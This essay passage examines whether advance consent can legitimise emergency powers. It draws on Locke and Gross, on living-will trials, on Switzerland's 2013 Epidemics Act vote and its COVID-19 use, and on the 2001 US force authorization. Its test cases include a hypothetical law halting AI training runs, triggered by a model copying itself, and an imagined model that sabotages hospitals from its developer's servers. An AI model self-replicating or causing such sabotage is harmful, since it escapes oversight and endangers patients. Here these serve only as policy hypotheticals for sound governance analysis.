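The public might have consented to a decision procedure made up of the written certificate, the 30-day limit, the hearing in court and the vote on any extension. The minister could then argue that she has the public's consent as long as she follows every step. But the director must first certify that the trigger has been met, and he can't honestly do that for a run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The act also has no procedure for correcting the rule.

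Parliament could have included a clause in the act letting the director lower the threshold by publishing an order with reasons. The minister could have relied on the order immediately, and it would have lapsed after 14 days unless parliament voted to keep it. H. L. A. Hart notes that in some fields cases vary so much that legislatures set a general standard, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, and leave a specialized body to make the detailed rules.

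This seems the best way to deal with the smaller model. The public would have agreed in advance that a particular person could change a particular number, by a known procedure and for a known time, so nobody would have to pretend that parliament had already decided the case. But the clause would have to apply only to that number and not to the rest of the trigger. If the director could also remove the requirement that a model has copied itself, the public would simply be trusting an official again.

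### Acting without the law

Even that clause would not cover some unforeseen cases. If a model in training stayed on its developer's computers but began sabotaging hospitals from there, the act would give the minister no power to intervene, however low the director set the threshold.

John Locke thought rulers had a power for such cases, which he called prerogative. The *Second Treatise of Government* defines it as the power to act at one's own discretion for the common good, "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it." He thought they needed it because legislatures aren't always in session, are too large to act quickly, and can't foresee everything. One of his examples is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. The power rests on a kind of consent, because the people permit their rulers to act this way and acquiesce afterward.

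On this view, the minister could halt the smaller run without authority from the act. But Locke also held that the people may define the prerogative by law, and that doing so takes away nothing that belonged to the ruler. A parliament that sets a threshold has arguably defined the prerogative in this way.

The main objection to prerogative is that nobody can stop a ruler who misuses it. Locke writes that between such a ruler and a legislature that meets only when he summons it, "there can be no judge on earth". The people can only "appeal to heaven", which Gross takes to mean revolution. A company could not realistically use that remedy if the minister wrongly halted its training run. Locke also repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors treat what the good ones did as precedent.

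Gross accepts that officials will sometimes go beyond the law. In his "extra-legal measures" model, an official who believes it necessary breaks the law, tells the public what she has done, and waits for its verdict. The public may punish her or ratify her action, for example by reelecting her or through legislation that protects her from liability. Gross wants this consent to be explicit, to concern the particular act, and to come afterwards, whereas Locke relied on general, unspoken acquiescence given beforehand. Gross draws on Thomas Jefferson, who compared such an official to a guardian who has made an unauthorized bargain for a child and later tells him, "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me".

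Captain Little's case ended this way in 1807, when Congress reimbursed him for the damages, though the seizure remained illegal. General Andrew Jackson imprisoned a judge in New Orleans in 1815, paid a $1,000 fine himself, and got the money back from Congress 29 years later. Likewise, the minister would halt the smaller run, admit that the act did not allow it, and accept that the company might sue her.

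Gross's approach has an advantage over the purpose reading. It doesn't require anyone to treat 4 × 10²⁵ as more than 10²⁶, so the threshold keeps its meaning. But it gives up advance consent entirely for the cases it covers. Under this approach, the old vote doesn't authorize the new act, and a new vote is needed.

Its critics object mainly that once officials may break the law whenever they judge it necessary, no law limits what they do. In one version of this objection, which Gross reports, an official who can override other duties can also override the duty to be candid. Even Jefferson, who thought his purchase of Louisiana went beyond the Constitution, said so in a private letter. Gross replies that officials will hesitate because they can't be sure of ratification, but that depends on the public being willing to refuse. Gross himself cites a legal scholar, Henry Monaghan, who thinks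 politics will almost always sustain a popular president at the expense of an individual or an isolated group. A small company whose model had just frightened the country would have little public support. Officials also face only a modest financial risk, since by Gross's account the US government almost always pays when someone successfully sues them for violating the Constitution.

### What a legislature's silence shows

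Suppose the minister halts the smaller run and parliament neither approves nor objects. Two years later she halts another small run and says parliament has plainly accepted her view of the act. For Locke, parliament's silence would be nearly enough to show consent, because people consent to prerogative by acquiescing in it. Under Gross's model, a public that decides "not to decide" has not ratified the official's action, and she may still have to answer for it.

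Gross seems right about this. Silence is evidence of agreement only if the members of parliament knew how the minister was reading the act, had a real chance to stop her, and would probably have spoken up if they disagreed. If she kept the order secret, they couldn't have agreed to it. If most of them belong to her party and hope for promotion, their silence is weak evidence of what they think. Even well-informed silence would show agreement only to what she did, which was to halt one run for 30 days after an escape. It couldn't show that she had parliament's consent on the day she gave the first order.

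Repeated silences can add up to a large change that nobody chose. Gross summarizes Walsh's study of Ireland, where the legislature passed emergency laws against terrorism and the police stretched them. The public, lawyers and judges went along with this, so the police began to use the powers against ordinary criminals. The legislature eventually voted to write the powers into ordinary criminal law, but hardly anyone noticed that the bill included emergency powers.

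Even the vote on renewing the Training Suspension Act after five years could be ambiguous. If members knew about the smaller run and renewed the act with the 10²⁶ figure unchanged, some might mean to endorse the minister's reading and others to reject it. The doubt would remain unless they changed the figure.

Parliament can also decide beforehand what its silence will mean. The act could keep the director's order in force after 14 days unless members voted it down by then, instead of letting it lapse. Silence would then be real, though weak, consent, because everyone would know its effect and opponents would know when to object. An order that lapses without a vote is still safer, for the same reason that a sunset clause is.

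## Living wills and the quality of decisions about hypothetical situations

A living will is a document in which a person says which treatments she would want if she became too ill to decide. It has much the same structure as the Training Suspension Act. The will's trigger is a medical condition and the loss of the capacity to choose, doctors usually certify that the trigger has been met, and the permitted action is to give or withhold a treatment. Unlike emergency laws, advance medical decisions have been tested in randomized trials.

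Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argued that the American policy of promoting living wills had failed. For the policy to work, they said, people must have living wills, know what they will want, and state it clearly. The document must then reach the people making the decision, who must understand and follow it. They thought that none of these conditions was met in practice and that most never could be. Only about 18 percent of Americans had a living will, despite decades of urging.

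### Better information, same care

Part of their evidence came from SUPPORT, a study in five US teaching hospitals that Connors, Dawson and colleagues published in 1995 as *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. The patients had life-threatening illnesses, and 47 percent died within six months. In the first phase, the researchers observed 4,301 patients and found that only 47 percent of doctors knew when their patients preferred to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

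In the second phase, a trial with 4,804 patients, the researchers randomized doctors by specialty group. Doctors of 2,652 patients received estimates of each patient's chances of survival and disability, and a trained nurse met repeatedly with patients, families and staff to find out what patients wanted and help them plan. The other 2,152 patients were the control group.

Almost nothing changed. In the intervention group, 40 percent of patients discussed their CPR preferences, against 37 percent in the control group. Doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders about as often and at about the same time in both groups (an adjusted ratio of 1.02, where 1 means no difference). Doctors' knowledge of patients' wishes came closest to improving, with a ratio of 1.22, but the 95 percent confidence interval was 0.99 to 1.49, so there may have been no effect.

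SUPPORT tested communication rather than living wills, so it doesn't show that a written instruction is useless. But its result is discouraging for anyone who expects professionals to change their routines once they know what people want. In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* (2000), Lynn, DeVries and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the trial, examined ten explanations for the result and found none adequate. These included that the nurses were too easy to ignore and that the whole approach was too polite.

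Written instructions may not reach the doctors who need them. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a review of the hospital charts of 182 patients with living wills, in which only 16 percent of the charts contained the document. Even when doctors have a living will, they may never decide that it applies. Joan Teno and colleagues found that doctors and families did not treat a directive as applicable until they saw the patient as "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then treatment looked pointless anyway. This failure by the certifier is easy to miss because nobody disobeys the instruction. A director who keeps waiting for better logs could defeat the Training Suspension Act in the same way.

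### Applying someone else's instructions

*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) tested whether a directive helps a relative work out what a patient wants. The study recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or older, each with a surrogate they had chosen to make decisions for them. Most surrogates were spouses (62 percent) or children (29 percent). The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses.

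Surrogates in the control group saw no directive. The other four groups read either a directive about specific scenarios or one about the patient's values, and either discussed it with the patient or didn't. None of the four predicted patients' wishes significantly better than the control group for any illness or treatment. Fagerlin and Schneider report that surrogates were right about 70 percent of the time with or without the document. Discussion made some pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better, which is a little worrying because accuracy had not improved.

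These scores measure only how well a surrogate's guess matches the patient's own answer about a hypothetical case. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out that researchers rely on this comparison because they cannot learn what incapacitated patients want. A surrogate could therefore score 100 percent and still carry out a choice that the patient would have regretted.

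A living will may help strangers more than it helps people who know the patient. Fagerlin and Schneider mention a study in which emergency-room doctors predicted patients' preferences more accurately when they had the living will. Another study found no such gain for primary care doctors. A plausible reason is that people who know the patient already have a picture of her and read the document in light of it. A minister who takes office years after parliament passed an emergency law is more like the emergency-room doctor, so a written record of what parliament wanted might help her more than living wills helped the spouses.

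### Whether the choice lasts

Two systematic reviews seem to disagree about how stable treatment preferences are. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) includes 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 later studies of 5,711 patients, and in 10 of them more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

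Much of the gap could come from how the review counted unstable patients. Murali and colleagues called a patient unstable if she changed her answer even once, and used the highest figure when a study reported several. Suppose that 10 percent of patients, chosen at random each time, change their answer between one interview and the next. Then 10 percent would count as unstable after two interviews and 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶) after seven, the most in any of the studies, even though the chance of a change between interviews stayed the same. The review did find that studies with more interviews reported more instability, by about 7 percentage points per extra interview, though that estimate rests on only 15 studies.

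If a patient changes her mind and then changes it back, her preferences are unstable by this definition, but her old directive may still be right when it applies. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study of 18 women who wanted to avoid anesthesia in childbirth. The women's preferences shifted toward pain relief during active labor, then back toward avoiding anesthesia next time after the birth. A doctor can't decide which preference to follow by counting the changes.

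The wording of the question can also change the answer. In another study they cite, 201 elderly people considered the same treatment under different descriptions. Only 12 percent chose it when it was described negatively, compared with 30 percent when it was described positively. About 77 percent changed their answer at least once, though the facts of the case stayed the same. This seems a more serious problem than changes over time, because it suggests that some people had no settled preference for a directive to record.

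Recording broad goals instead of specific choices might help. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports that 86 percent of frail older people kept giving the same importance to being comfortable, but only 61 percent did so for extending life. But nearly everyone wants to be comfortable, so that goal rarely settles whether to use a ventilator. Fagerlin and Schneider describe how drafters of living wills began with general statements, found them too vague, turned to detailed questionnaires that patients couldn't follow, and then tried asking about values. Drafters of emergency triggers face the same choice between vague and narrow wording.

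Narrow wording can mislead too. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes a fit older woman who said firmly that she would never want to be "on machines". She became unsure when her visitor asked whether she would accept them temporarily, with a chance of getting back to normal. She had apparently been thinking of a terminal illness, but COVID-19 was often not terminal.

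### An hour of guided planning

The best evidence against Fagerlin and Schneider's pessimism came from a 2010 study in Melbourne. *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care*, by Detering, Hancock and colleagues, describes a trial of 309 hospital patients aged 80 or older, 154 of whom were randomly offered planning with a trained facilitator. The discussions took a median of 60 minutes over one to three meetings, and families attended 72 percent of them. In a study of ordinary American doctors that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, the median discussion lasted 5.6 minutes. The Melbourne staff filed the resulting plans where treating doctors would find them.

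Fifty-six patients died within six months. Doctors knew and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who had been offered planning (86 percent), but of only 8 of the 27 in the control group (30 percent). Five relatives of the dead patients in the planning group had serious symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 15 in the control group.

The effect is large, but it comes from 56 deaths in one hospital. The researchers also excluded patients who were already incompetent, had no family or didn't speak English. The measure counts a case as a failure if nobody knew the patient's wishes. When doctors knew a patient's wishes, they followed them in 33 of 36 cases across both groups, so the program seems to have worked mainly by finding out what patients wanted and getting that information to the right people. That contradicts the claim that those steps are hopeless, but six months is too short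 to show whether a plan would still suit a patient ten years later.

Before the trial began, 114 of the 154 patients in the planning group said they would want life-prolonging treatment. Of the 108 who later expressed wishes in the planning sessions, only 3 gave an unqualified yes. Another 39 said yes if the doctor expected a good outcome, 39 said no, and 25 left it to a doctor or surrogate. Some of this difference must come from the options offered, since the first interview recorded only yes, no or don't know. Still, a quick yes to a hypothetical question evidently left out conditions that mattered to the patients.

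Fagerlin and Schneider might accept much of this. They exempted patients whose situation is plain and whose crisis is imminent from their criticism, and they objected to a policy of getting everyone to sign. They recommended replacing living wills with durable powers of attorney, which name a person to decide, because that person will know more when the decision arises than the patient could have known in advance. Many patients seem to agree, since 78 percent of those in SUPPORT preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor. Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning*, likewise wanted planning to prepare patients and surrogates to decide well at the time.

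### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

Some people with severe mental illness want doctors to follow their earlier choices even if they object during a crisis. They can write a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, in which they consent in advance to compulsory admission or treatment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign it, and that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, with an update in 2020.

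*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a survey that a British charity sent to 20,134 people. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77 percent thought a self-binding directive was a good idea and 10 percent did not. Among the 463 supporters who gave clear reasons, 89 percent said that illness distorted their thinking. True support may be lower, because the response rate was under 6 percent and the question began by saying that some people thought the directives were a good idea. The survey also did not measure what happens when doctors use the directives.

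Supporters have an unusual advantage over people who write living wills, because bipolar episodes recur. Many respondents knew what a crisis was like. Of those who gave reasons, 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 percent had been formally detained. They could also judge afterwards whether the treatment had been right. A parliament legislating for a kind of emergency its country has never had is more like someone writing a living will.

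The main difficulty is deciding when a directive should take effect. It is most useful early in an episode, before the harm is done, but the patient may still be able to make her own decisions then. If doctors wait until she clearly can't, they may act too late, and if they act sooner, they may override a competent refusal. Of the 65 respondents who rejected the directives and gave reasons, 40 percent defended the validity of their thinking when unwell.

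### When the earlier choice no longer suits the patient

A patient with dementia may never recover to say which choice she endorses. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this problem using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, and that she then caught pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

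Dworkin thought doctors should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes one's life as a whole go well. Margo still has experiential interests but can no longer form views about her critical interests. Her earlier judgment is therefore the only one she has made about her life as a whole, and Dworkin held that her right to make it, which he called precedent autonomy, survives her loss of capacity.

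Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the healthy Margo didn't know what living with dementia would be like, and that many people care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. She also questioned whether the later Margo is the same person in the sense that would let the earlier Margo decide for her. Either way, Dresser thought the state had good reason to protect the later Margo, who enjoys her life.

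The studies of framing and instability support Dresser's point about knowledge. They can't settle her moral disagreement with Dworkin, since a woman who had nursed her mother through dementia might understand the disease well and still sign a living will. Dworkin's argument seems strongest for that woman, and weak for someone who ticked a box on a form.

### From one patient to a public

Wording and haste probably affect how voters and legislators answer hypothetical questions, as they do with patients. A parliament could borrow from the Melbourne facilitators by taking its members through specific cases, including some where a shutdown does serious harm, and asking what conditions they would attach. It could also make sure that the officials who would use the law have read it and know where to find it.

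The instability of individual preferences carries over less directly to democratic decisions. If 60 people in 100 support a power, and 12 supporters and 12 opponents then swap sides, 24 people have changed their minds but support is still 60 percent. In *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues report that Americans' treatment preferences are collectively stable in this way. But an emergency can frighten everyone at once and push opinion in one direction.

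A living will mainly governs the body of the person who signed it, but a vote also governs the people who voted against it, so Waldron's objection from disagreement applies. Philosophers debate whether Margo has become a different person, but a public certainly comes to include people who were children, or not yet citizens, when the vote took place.

Under Dworkin's argument, an old vote has very little authority over a new one. He gave precedence to Margo's earlier choice because she could no longer make another of the same kind, and he accepted that a competent person may change her mind. A parliament in an emergency can still choose again once its members meet. By that standard, the 30 days in the Training Suspension Act look too long, since most parliaments could vote within a week or two.

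## Switzerland's 2013 vote on epidemic powers and their use in 2020

In most countries only legislators vote on emergency powers, but in Switzerland the public has voted on them directly. On September 22, 2013, Swiss voters approved a new Epidemics Act, and in March 2020 the government used the broadest power in it to close much of the country. Advance consent can hardly be more direct than a popular vote, so the case is a good test of how much people agree to when they give it.

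### Three levels of emergency

According to Strasser's *Warnungen vor Zwangsimpfungen schrecken die Mehrheit nicht* (2019), the lung disease SARS in 2002 and H1N1 influenza in 2009 led the government to revise a 1970 law, resulting in the new act. The act divides powers between the 26 cantons (Switzerland's states) and the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, in what the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Communicable Diseases Legislation* calls a three-stage model.

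| Level | Condition | Who acts | What they may order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A disease could spread among the population | The cantons | Ban events, close schools and private businesses, restrict access to buildings and areas |
| Special (Article 6) | The ordinary authorities can't control an outbreak, and it seriously threatens public health, the economy or other areas of life, or is especially likely to spread. Alternatively, the World Health Organization (WHO) has declared an international emergency that threatens public health in Switzerland | The Federal Council, after consulting the cantons | Measures for individuals or the whole population, duties for doctors, compulsory vaccination for certain groups |
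| Extraordinary (Article 7) | An "extraordinary situation" requires it | The Federal Council | "The necessary measures", in all or part of the country |

Under the act, the Federal Council both judges whether the conditions for the two upper levels hold and uses the powers, with no separate certifier. At the special level it must at least satisfy listed conditions, one of which depends on a finding by the WHO.

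Article 7 is a single sentence that doesn't define an extraordinary situation, list the permitted measures or set a time limit. It lacks nearly everything that the Training Suspension Act spells out. Because the trigger is undefined, it would almost certainly cover an epidemic that nobody foresaw, but voters could not have learned what the government might do to them even by reading Article 7 carefully.

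### A quiet campaign about vaccination

Parliament passed the act by 149 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 2 in the other, with some abstentions. It went to a popular vote only because opponents collected 77,360 valid signatures, enough to force one (Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, 2013). Daniel Trappitsch, a natural health practitioner who ran a network critical of vaccination, led the campaign. Christian groups joined because they feared that schools would teach young children about sex under the heading of disease prevention, and the youth wing of the right-wing Swiss People's Party objected to concentrating power in the federal government.

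Before a national vote, every Swiss voter receives an official booklet. The one for this vote, the Federal Council's *Volksabstimmung vom 22. September 2013* (2013), has eight pages explaining the act and giving the arguments for and against it. These pages cover vaccination, hospital infections, antibiotic resistance, data protection, sex education and the influence of the WHO. Neither side mentions closing schools or businesses. Those powers appear only in the text of the act, which fills the next 26 pages.

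Voters had to read the statute to find the power to order closures, though the government did not hide it. Opponents came closest to raising the subject in a leaflet from the campaign Nein zum Impfzwang ("No to compulsory vaccination"). It warned that the Federal Council would gain extensive powers over people's right to decide for themselves, and that a cold crossing a border might be enough to trigger coercive measures.

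The two sides also disagreed about how the act would affect compulsory vaccination. The 1970 law already let cantons require vaccination. The new act limited that power to particular groups facing a substantial danger, but gave the Federal Council a similar power. Neither law allowed officials to vaccinate anyone by force. The booklet gave the example of an unvaccinated hospital worker who might have to move to another ward temporarily.

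The act passed with 60.0 percent of the vote, on a turnout of 46.8 percent, which means that about 27 percent of eligible voters said yes. Only four small cantons and half-cantons voted no. (The Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 22. September 2013* (2013) implies 59.0 percent, apparently because it swapped Geneva's figures with those for a law on petrol station shops. Swapping them back gives exactly the number of valid ballots reported by the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Bundesgesetz über die Bekämpfung übertragbarer Krankheiten des Menschen (Epidemiengesetz), Abstimmung vom 22.09.2013*.)

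### What voters thought they had approved

Within 13 days of the vote, interviewers telephoned 1,513 eligible voters and asked what the act was about. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 22. September 2013* (Fossati, Milic and Widmer 2013) reports that 51 percent of those who had voted said it was about compulsory vaccination. Ten percent mentioned new powers for the Federal Council in an epidemic, and 3 percent mentioned measures against epidemics in general. Another 17 percent could not say what they had voted on.

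Many of the 51 percent who talked about compulsory vaccination believed that the act was introducing it for the first time, but more than half of the 51 percent still voted yes. The main reason yes voters gave was protecting the population for 21 percent, support for compulsory vaccination or vaccination generally for 20 percent, and more powers for the Federal Council for 18 percent. Among no voters, 60 percent cited compulsion or personal freedom over vaccination, and 9 percent objected to more power for the Federal Council.

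These figures suggest that few voters had closures in mind, but they don't prove it. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, none of which was about closures, so someone who answered "they can shut the schools" would probably have been counted in the 10 percent or the 3 percent. The published figures for what the act was about also include only each person's first answer, so a voter who mentioned vaccination might have known about closures too. None of the six campaign arguments that interviewers read out concerned closures, presumably because nobody had campaigned on them.

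The dispute over vaccination probably brought the Epidemics Act most of the attention it received, but focused that attention on one clause. It seems doubtful that voters would otherwise have discussed the closure powers. Fossati and colleagues found that there was hardly any public campaign, and an initiative on the same ballot to abolish conscription got more attention. Without the opponents of vaccination, there would have been no popular vote. A year earlier, some of the same opponents had forced a vote on a law about animal diseases, and Swissinfo reported a turnout of only 27.4 percent.

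Many voters relied on other people's judgment. Two weeks before the vote, 44 percent of those who voted were still undecided, and 38 percent found the decision difficult, compared with 9 percent for the vote on conscription. Sixteen percent of yes voters said they had followed a recommendation, usually the government's. Among voters who trusted the government, 69 percent voted yes, compared with 40 percent of those who distrusted it.

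This suggests that voters were partly approving the officials who would apply the rules, rather than the rules themselves. Trusting officials is understandable when a law runs to 26 pages and nearly all of parliament supports it. But voters were trusting the government of 2013, and different ministers might later hold the powers.

### March 2020

On March 16, 2020, the Federal Council declared an extraordinary situation because of COVID-19. It had already stopped classroom teaching. It now closed restaurants, bars, leisure facilities and most shops, and within days it banned public gatherings of more than five people. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance 2 on measures to combat the coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) set out these measures. In the version of June 20, its preamble cites only Article 7 of the Epidemics Act.

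The government also had to keep closed businesses from going bankrupt, but the act gave it no power to guarantee loans or replace lost earnings. It did both under Article 185 of the constitution, which lets the Federal Council issue temporary orders against serious threats to public order or security. The planners of 2013 had thought much more about stopping a disease than about paying for the consequences. Anyone drafting a power to shut down AI systems could make the same mistake by not planning for the hospitals or banks that might depend on those systems.

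When the government sent the bill to parliament in 2010, it described Article 7 as restating, for epidemics, the power in Article 185 of the constitution. If that is right, the Federal Council could have ordered much the same closures after a no vote in 2013, so voters could not really have refused the power. Their yes may still have made the closures more legitimate by adding the support of a recent majority to an old constitutional clause.

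Voters did have a real choice about the special level, and the government later used that level for closures too. In autumn 2020 it first pressed the cantons to impose stricter rules. When cases stayed high, it ordered restaurants and cultural and leisure venues to close on December 18, with some exceptions for cantons that had few infections. It used the rules for the special situation, which suggests that the more definite trigger in Article 6 was enough for much of what the government wanted. But consulting the cantons takes time, and the Federal Council may have thought in March that it didn't have time to do so.

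Compulsory vaccination dominated the 2013 campaign. According to The Swiss Times' *Three-quarters majority rejects stop vaccination initiative* (2024), federal authorities have never imposed it. Voters hardly discussed the powers that the government later used to close schools.

Whether the vote authorized the closures depends on which account of consent one accepts. The closures fit both the wording of the act and its purpose of preventing the spread of disease. On the democratic view of authority, that is probably enough, because citizens had an equal vote on a published law, and the view doesn't require proof that each of them understood it. On a view like Locke's, which bases authority on the agreement of the people who must obey, the evidence of consent is weak, because most voters approved the act but few seem to have had a month of closed shops in mind.

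### Voting during the emergency

In September 2020 parliament passed a COVID-19 Act, which gave the relief measures and some other emergency rules a firmer legal basis. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance 3 on Measures to Combat the Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), as it stood in March 2022, cites this act before any other. Opponents forced three popular votes on the act or changes to it.

The first two votes took place during the pandemic. In the first, in June 2021, 60.2 percent voted yes. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Popular votes* puts the yes share at 62.0 percent and turnout at 65.7 percent for the second, on November 28, 2021. Turnout was 19 percentage points higher than in 2013, though the yes share had hardly changed.

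By then voters had lived under emergency rules for more than a year and could judge them by their effects. They were also deciding about rules already in use. Goillandeau (2021), in *Swiss voters approve government's pandemic response in referendum*, notes that parliament had adopted the changes eight months before the November vote. The vote was therefore closer to the explicit approval after the event that Gross wanted than to advance consent. But the COVID-19 Act dealt largely with financial aid and certificates of vaccination or recovery, while the closures continued to rest on the Epidemics Act. The Swiss never voted directly on the closures, before or after they happened.

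The third vote, on June 18, 2023, again concerned an emergency that might not come. Parliament wanted to extend some of the provisions until mid-2024. The Swiss Federal Council's *COVID-19 Act* (2023) argued that dangerous variants could still appear and that the authorities needed to be able to act quickly. Turnout fell to 42.5 percent, below the 2013 level.

The pattern suggests that people pay attention to emergency powers while they are living under them. Turnout is only a rough measure of attention, because people also turn out for other questions on the ballot. In November 2021, turnout for a popular initiative on nursing was 65.3 percent, almost the same as for the COVID-19 question. The conscription vote may likewise have raised turnout for the Epidemics Act. A safer conclusion is that few people had a reason to study the act when they voted on it in 2013, and that even a pandemic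 did not create lasting interest.

### Who gains by preparing

Politicians have little reason to correct this. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across US counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though the paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

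Their study concerns money rather than legal powers, and voters may find it hard to notice a flood that a levee prevented. But a careful trigger or a rehearsed procedure is at least as hard to notice as a levee. A minister who spends a year improving an emergency law can expect little thanks, while people who fear one of its clauses have a strong reason to organize. In Switzerland those people were opponents of vaccination, and for an AI law they might be developers who give their models away. The public could then debate the clause those developers fear while a broader one passed without comment.

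If a pollster asks whether the government should have emergency power to halt a dangerous AI system, the word "dangerous" implies that somebody has correctly certified the danger. Respondents don't have to consider that the certification could be mistaken, or that a shutdown could disable a service they use. A pollster could ask them, as the Swiss interviewers did, to say in their own words what the power would allow. If half of them described it incorrectly, a large majority in favor would be weak evidence of consent.

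## The 2001 authorization of force after the September 11 attacks

Unlike the Swiss voters, who approved a broad power that few of them had discussed, the US Congress considered and rejected a broad power to use force in September 2001, then granted a narrower one. Over the next 15 years, presidents used the narrower law to fight groups that had taken no part in the September 11 attacks.

Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force three days after al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Congress was responding to an attack that had already happened, so the law was hardly an advance authorization at first. It became one when presidents applied it to enemies that did not exist when Congress voted.

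### What Congress agreed to

On September 12, the White House sent congressional leaders a draft authorization, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007). The draft would have allowed force against those responsible for the attacks, and also to "deter and pre-empt" any later terrorism or aggression against the country. The Congressional Research Service thinks the second part would have let the president attack any nation, group or person in the world at his sole discretion, with no time limit. Leading members of Congress objected, and negotiators removed that part. Senators John McCain and John Kerry, both Vietnam veterans, were among those who claimed credit for narrowing the request, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001).

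The *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001), as passed, let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons that "he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided the terrorist attacks", or harbored those who did. Its stated aim was limited to preventing future terrorism against the United States by "such nations, organizations or persons".

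The Senate approved this text by 98 votes to 0 on the morning of September 14, and the House by 420 to 1 that night. Party leaders had negotiated it themselves, so no committee reported on it. The Senate had also agreed to hold no more votes until the middle of the following week, so any amendment in the House would have delayed the law by days. The House rejected a motion that would have required the president to report every 60 days. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader in 2001, wrote in 2005 that the administration had tried to add the words "in the United States and" minutes before the vote and that he had refused, though the official record doesn't mention this.

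Members of Congress disagreed about how much power they were granting when they passed the law. Bradley and Goldsmith (2005), in *Congressional Authorization and the War on Terrorism*, quote Senator Carl Levin, who said the law did not allow force against anyone uninvolved in the attacks. Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for Washington, DC, thought the law's only limit was the "slim anchor" of its reference to September 11. Barbara Lee, who cast the only vote against it, feared a repeat of the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, the 1964 law that presidents used to fight the Vietnam War.

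Compared with the Training Suspension Act, the law had a fairly clear trigger but few other limits. The president determined who had been involved in the attacks and could then use force against them. Congress set no end date or review procedure. It did declare that the law met the requirements of the War Powers Resolution, so the resolution's sixty-day limit on unauthorized fighting did not apply.

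The permitted actions were also open to interpretation. In 2004, a majority of the Supreme Court concluded that "force" included detaining enemy fighters captured in Afghanistan, even those who were US citizens. President George W. Bush's lawyers argued that the law also allowed electronic surveillance without approval from the special court that normally authorizes it. A federal judge disagreed in 2006, but an appeals court threw out her ruling because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

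### From the attackers to "associated forces"

The phrase "associated forces" does not appear in the 2001 law. The Defense Department used it in July 2004, when it defined the people it could hold at Guantánamo Bay as those who were part of or supporting the Taliban, al-Qaeda, or "associated forces" fighting the United States or its partners.

Bradley and Goldsmith, who had both recently worked in the Bush administration, wrote the most careful early defense of this extension. They accepted that the authorization doesn't cover an individual with no connection to the attacks as a "person", even if he later takes up terrorism. But he can join an "organization" that is covered. Al-Qaeda remained the same organization when it recruited someone in 2002, just as the German army remained the enemy when it called up new soldiers. They then argued that a whole group can join in the same way, because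 otherwise al-Qaeda could escape the authorization by changing its name or structure.

To decide how closely a group must be tied to al-Qaeda, they borrowed from the law of neutrality between states, under which a neutral state that systematically helps one side can become a co-belligerent, or party to the war. By analogy, the 2001 authorization would cover a group that acts as al-Qaeda's agent, joins its attacks on the United States, or systematically supplies it with military resources. Their historical example was Vichy France, the French government that collaborated with Germany in the Second World War. Congress had never declared war on it, but US forces attacked its troops in North Africa in 1942 without legal controversy.

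The argument about recruits is convincing, but the one about separate groups is weaker. Congress listed the connections that mattered, and helping al-Qaeda after the attacks is not among them. Congress had also just removed the language that would have covered future terrorists generally. The Vichy example gives the argument less support than it seems to, because the declaration of war on Germany did not limit the enemy to those who had taken part in a particular attack. Still, co-belligerency does set a limit, since it excludes a group that merely admires al-Qaeda or shares its beliefs.

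Congress later gave the extension some support. In March 2009, the Obama administration told a federal court that the 2001 law let it detain people who were part of, or substantially supported, al-Qaeda, the Taliban or associated forces. Judges broadly accepted this, and Congress put the same categories into the defense authorization act for 2012. *Obama's AUMF Legacy* (Bradley and Goldsmith 2016) treats that act as an endorsement of the administration's position. A House committee had said outright that it supported the 2009 interpretation.

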